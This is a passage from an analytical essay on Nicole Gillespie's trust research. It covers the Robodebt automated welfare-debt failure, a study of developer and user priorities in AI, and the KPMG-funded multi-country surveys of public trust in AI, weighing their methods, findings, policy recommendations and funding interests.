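Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the disaster to limits on what the software and the people around it could do. The software could not account for recipients' irregular work, and Centrelink's instructions prevented staff from looking into individual cases. The politicians and managers in charge had "tunnel vision" and saw recipients as suspects. The ruling party had promised to balance the budget by cracking down on welfare fraud.

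They left the tax office, legal experts and the government's own digital agency out of the design and did little testing. Their risk plan covered only a shortage of resources, although the Australian Council of Social Service had warned of hardship for vulnerable people. Once the scheme was running, financial and political incentives discouraged them from making major changes.

This explains how the scheme started better than why it lasted. Officials may have overlooked the flaw in 2016, but by 2017 the Senate committee, Centrelink's own staff and the tribunal had all pointed out serious problems. The researchers leave open whether the leaders were unable or unwilling to see them. Better information might have helped if they were unable, but it would probably have taken a court to stop them if they were unwilling. The teaching case relies on official reports, submissions to the Senate and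 press coverage, so it gives limited insight into the leaders' own thinking.

### Trust in the system and trust in the institution

Most people who received a Robodebt letter probably knew nothing about the algorithm. They saw a demand from their government, and Rinta-Kahila believes that many paid because they were scared. Their payments were not a sign of trust, and neither was the obedience of the people who followed an untrustworthy robot's instructions.

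The software failed on ability, because it could not work out what people owed. The government also failed on benevolence and integrity, since it shifted its legal duty onto people with little money and kept collecting after repeated warnings. Better software would have solved only the first problem. An agency that cared about accuracy could have used the same faulty program, checked its results by hand and withdrawn it after the first complaints. The revised letters made the system more transparent by disclosing the averaging, but the debts were still unlawful.

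The University of Queensland concluded that Robodebt eroded public trust in the government's ability to manage social services. Braithwaite, in *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt* (2020), went further and linked Robodebt to a loss of government integrity that threatens democracy. Some loss of trust seems very likely, but the teaching case contains evidence of distress, complaints and legal defeats, not measurements of trust before and after.

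The researchers recommended that governments test automated systems thoroughly before and after release, and use them to support expert staff instead of replacing them. In the Australian National University's *Robo-don't misuse algorithmic decision-making systems*, Gregor contrasted Robodebt with a child protection agency in New Zealand, where an algorithm improved outcomes on balance and staff could overrule it in individual cases. In 2026 Gillespie, Lockey and four colleagues published a case study of how a public service can show that its use of AI is trustworthy.

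### What developers and users care about

Robodebt's designers had given little thought to the people who would receive the letters. A study led by William Bingley, with Gillespie and Lockey among its ten authors, looked at a milder problem, that well-meaning developers and the people who use their products may care about different things.

Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, surveyed 75 AI developers and 130 users. They sorted the written answers by theme and compared them with published guidelines for "human-centred" AI, which is meant to put people's needs ahead of the technology. Both groups cared about whether AI worked well. Its social impact was central to users' good experiences but less of a priority for developers. Users cared more about being understood by AI than about understanding it. Developers were concerned about ethics, privacy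 and security, as the guidelines recommend, but these were not major themes in users' answers.

Bingley and colleagues concluded that developers concentrate on avoiding harm and should pay more attention to what people need in their lives. But the study compared developers' priorities with users' experiences, so some of the difference may arise because the two groups were describing different things. People who do not mention privacy when describing a useful product may still care a great deal about it after a data leak.

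The result also seems to conflict with the 2020 model's emphasis on explanation. The conflict is smaller if the need for an explanation depends on the situation. Someone whose music app recommends a bad song can skip it, but a person who receives a false debt needs to know how the agency calculated it in order to challenge it.

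## The surveys of public trust in AI and her policy views

Gillespie's best-known work on AI is a series of four surveys run with KPMG. The first, in 2020, covered only Australians. The second covered five countries in 2021, and the third surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) extended the series to 47 countries. It appears to be the latest in the series as of December 2026, so the newest answers are about two years old.

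### Who answered

Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 adults completed the questionnaire online, with just over 1,000 in each country. They came from survey panels supplied by the research company Dynata. The team matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, usually to within five percentage points. Professional translators put the questions into local languages, and different translators translated them back into English to check that the meaning had not changed. The team removed people who answered too fast or failed attention checks.

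The samples from eight countries still had too few people over 65. In Slovenia, for example, they made up 11% of the sample but 27% of the population. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the population, and those in emerging economies were generally better educated. In India, 87% of respondents had a degree.

An online panel also misses people who are offline, which matters more in Nigeria than in Norway. The differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, but statistical adjustments cannot supply the opinions of people the survey didn't reach.

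Each country contributes about the same number of people to the global averages, so Estonia has as much weight as India. The average of 46% therefore describes these 47 samples, not the world's population.

### Four kinds of AI

People may welcome AI in a hospital but object to it in a job interview, so the researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four subjects: generative AI, which produces text or images on request; AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients; AI that helps managers hire and promote staff; or AI in general. Respondents read a short description before answering. Because the assignment was random, differences between the four groups should reflect the subject rather than the kind of people in each group.

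Respondents were most willing to trust healthcare AI, at 52%, compared with 42% to 45% for the others. This may be partly because they read that the system was "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which assumes that it works.

### Measuring trust in a machine

Seven questions measured trust. They were adapted from Gillespie's earlier work on willingness to be vulnerable and asked, among other things, how willing people were to rely on a system's output and to share information about themselves with it. Nine other questions measured trustworthiness by asking whether people believed AI systems were accurate, helpful, safe and ethically sound.

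Overall, 58% saw AI as trustworthy but only 46% were willing to trust it. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the difference to the risk involved in trusting AI. People also had more faith in AI's technical ability (65%) than in its safety and ethics (52%).

Gillespie's 2003 questionnaire had the advantage of never using the word "trust". The AI version includes a question about willingness to "trust AI systems", and people in 47 countries may understand that word differently.

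Some philosophers would object to the idea of trusting AI. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance because only trust can be betrayed. Someone whose alarm clock fails is disappointed but not betrayed. Mark Ryan applied a similar argument to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), concluding that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no feelings towards them and cannot bear responsibility for what it does.

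Gillespie and her colleagues define trust more broadly, as requiring only vulnerability and positive expectations. The disagreement has little effect on their results, because a follower of Baier could accept most of the survey answers as evidence about reliance. But it raises the question of whom people distrust when they say they distrust AI. Leibner (2026), in *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution*, argues that the public doubts the intentions of technology leaders more than the technology.

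The survey included separate questions about confidence in different institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest. In advanced economies, at least 78% of respondents had moderate or high confidence in universities and healthcare institutions, compared with 64% for big technology companies and 58% for governments. People's answers about "AI" in general may therefore depend on which institution they imagine using it.

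### Use, trust and regulation

The headline figure, that 66% of people use AI regularly, counts those who use it every few months. Only 21% use it on most days. Desmarais (2025) wrongly reported in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* that a vast majority use AI every day.

Of the people surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neutral. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) counted the neutral group as unwilling when it reported that more than half of people were unwilling to trust AI.

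Seventy per cent of respondents agreed that AI needs regulation. India was the only country without a majority in favour, at 48%. Only 43% of respondents considered existing laws and safeguards adequate, although 83% did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country.

Gillespie and colleagues describe these results as a "public mandate" for regulation. Most respondents clearly want rules, but their answers give lawmakers little help in choosing which ones. International law was the most popular option, at 76%, and every other option also had majority support, including regulation by the AI industry (65%). Respondents did not have to choose between the options or consider their costs.

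### Advanced and emerging economies

People in emerging economies used AI more and trusted it more. Australians were more sceptical than the average for advanced economies.

| Share of respondents who… | All | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use AI at least every few months | 66% | 58% | 80% | 50% |
| are willing to trust AI | 46% | 39% | 57% | 36% |
| accept its use at least moderately | 72% | 65% | 84% | 49% |
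| have had AI training or education | 39% | 32% | 50% | 24% |
| think the benefits outweigh the risks | 42% | 38% | 50% | 30% |
| consider current safeguards adequate | 43% | 37% | 55% | 30% |
| feel worried about AI | 61% | 64% | 56% | 62% |

Willingness to trust AI ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland. Gillespie and her colleagues suggest that AI has more to offer where doctors or other services are scarce. People in some countries may also agree more readily with survey statements, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because concern about AI's risks was almost the same in advanced economies (79%) and emerging ones (78%).

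The samples probably exaggerate the gap, because online panels in emerging economies tend to attract wealthier people, and across the survey people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes. The researchers controlled for age and education in their checks, but not for income. Still, an Ipsos survey for Google also found especially positive attitudes in emerging economies.

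Emerging economies' lead in AI literacy may also partly reflect greater confidence. In these economies, 74% of respondents said they could use AI effectively, compared with 51% in advanced economies. The gap was much smaller, at 70% against 61%, when the researchers tested whether people knew that social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use AI.

Of the 47 countries surveyed, Australia had the lowest share of people who believed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. *The Australian Story* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 54% of Australians considered AI technically competent but only 41% considered it safe and secure. Support for regulation was above average, at 77%, although 90% knew of no Australian law or policy on AI.

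### What predicts trust

The researchers used structural equation modelling, a method for estimating how strongly several factors relate to an outcome when considered together. They compared four influences on trust:

- **Institutional (0.62):** belief that safeguards are adequate, and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI.
- **Motivational (0.23):** expected benefits.
- **Knowledge (0.11):** training, understanding and confidence in using AI.
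- **Uncertainty (−0.08):** concern about risks.

The numbers show each factor's relative strength. If two people are alike on the other three factors but one scores a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher on the institutional factor, the model predicts that person's trust will be 0.62 standard deviations higher. Trust in turn predicted acceptance of AI, with a strength of 0.43.

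The model cannot establish that better laws would make people trust AI. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes, since the same people answered every question at the same time. People who already trust AI may assume that someone has made it safe, and people who trust authorities in general may give favourable answers to both sets of questions.

The institutional factor also overlaps with trust. One of its questions was whether there were enough safeguards to make respondents "feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is close to asking whether they trust it. The model's measure of trust also combines willingness to trust with perceived trustworthiness, which the questionnaire had separated. Both choices probably make the relationship between the institutional factor and trust look stronger.

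Most respondents knew of no relevant law, so the factor probably reflects general faith in institutions more than opinions of particular rules. People covered by the European Union's AI Act were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to consider regulation adequate. This is a weak test, because the Act's first obligations took effect in February 2025, just after the survey ended.

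### Has trust fallen since 2022?

The researchers repeated some of their 2022 questions in the same 17 countries. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw it as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. The share of employees who used AI at work, even rarely, rose from 54% to 67%.

These figures come from separate samples, so they show that the public in those countries became warier on average, but not that any particular person did. Gillespie and her colleagues suggest that people lowered their expectations after seeing chatbots make things up. That is plausible, but news coverage could have had the same effect on people who had never used a chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, as Gillespie and her co-authors urged in their 2006 review of research on trust.

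The comparison also leaves out generative AI, because the 2022 survey had no questions about it. The falling figures are for healthcare AI, hiring AI and AI in general.

Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues reported in *A survey of over 17,000 people* that one in two employees were willing to trust AI at work in 2022. The 2025 report gives 53% across all 47 countries, but only the 17 countries covered by both surveys allow a fair comparison. In those countries, average trust in AI at work fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale.

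### Unchecked and hidden use at work

The 2025 survey included 32,352 working people, of whom 58% used AI at work at least every few months. Among employees who used it:

- 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it;
- 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it;
- 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it;
- 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own;
- 48% had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool.

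These figures include people who had done so only rarely. For example, 42% at least sometimes relied on output they had not evaluated, and another 24% did so rarely. But employees may have been reluctant to admit misconduct, even anonymously, so the true figures could be higher.

Breaches of company rules were most common where employers had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy to guide its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues infer that bans may not work. The figures show that many employees ignore bans, but workplaces with no policy have fewer rules to break, and employers may have introduced bans because staff were already misusing AI.

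### What she asks of governments, employers and developers

The survey results are what respondents said. Gillespie's recommendations are her own judgements about what should follow.

Gillespie and her co-authors want governments to speed up "effective and enforceable" regulation and coordinate it internationally. They also recommend educating the public about AI and about existing legal rights, such as the right under the EU's AI Act to know when you are dealing with a chatbot. Such education would address low awareness of the law more directly than new legislation alone.

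The report calls on employers to set clear rules, provide training, name people who are accountable for AI, and talk honestly with staff about how they use it. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, add that "governance only works when it shapes everyday behaviours". "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks good but that colleagues have to fix. Lockey and Gillespie advise employees to first ask, "Is AI the best way to do this task?" If they go ahead, they should check the output as an editor would and, when the stakes are high, explain how they used AI and what they checked.

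However, Lockey and Gillespie acknowledge earlier findings that people who admit to using AI can lose their colleagues' trust. An employee may therefore have good reason to hide it, and a rule requiring disclosure will not remove that reason. This supports the report's advice that managers should make it safe to be open about using AI.

Some of Gillespie's recommendations are for developers and organisations that deploy AI. In a 2021 University of Queensland news release, she called for "ethical AI practices, including increased data privacy, human oversight, transparency, fairness and accountability" and suggested ethics review boards. The 2025 report also recommends designing systems to protect privacy from the start, letting people challenge or override a system's output, and having independent checks. It recommends that media and social media companies check facts and help users recognise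 AI-generated content.

In the survey, 83% said assurances of this kind would make them more willing to trust AI. But an ethics board can reassure the public without making a system safer. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. Gillespie and her co-authors largely agree, writing that "high levels of trust and use of AI are not simply end goals" and describing the lower trust in advanced economies as "appropriate rational caution" rather than a deficit.

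Their survey measured opinions of AI, not how well the systems perform, so it cannot show whose trust is well placed. Nigerians may trust AI too much, Finns may trust it too little, or both may be right about the AI they encounter. The report's language is also inconsistent, because elsewhere it calls low trust a "critical challenge" and offers ways to increase adoption.

### KPMG's role

KPMG has an interest in AI adoption because it sells advice on AI. Companies that follow the report's recommendations on governance, training and independent assurance may hire a firm like KPMG to help. KPMG International and KPMG Australia helped fund the survey, along with the University of Melbourne. The research partnership with KPMG Australia also supports Gillespie's chair and pays for Lockey's position.

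The report states that the university team worked independently, although it took advice from a board that included industry experts. The researchers disclose the funding, as Lockey and Gillespie do in their article on workslop. (That article's main example of careless AI use is an error-filled government report by Deloitte, one of KPMG's competitors.)

Some of the results are inconvenient for a firm that sells AI services. Trust had fallen, many employees reported mistakes, and independent assurance was the least popular of the eight safeguards, at 74%. I see no sign that the team suppressed unwelcome findings, but funding could still affect which questions researchers ask and which solutions they emphasise. The report devotes much more space to how organisations can adopt AI responsibly than to when they should not use it.

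The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, have surveyed attitudes to AI without KPMG's involvement. Their *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) found that 72% of people in the UK would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% in their previous survey in 2022–23. The question differs from Gillespie's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but she also found that British respondents attached more importance to safeguards in 2024 than in 2022. This agreement makes it unlikely that KPMG's funding produced the demand for regulation, though it does not test the report's figures for trust.
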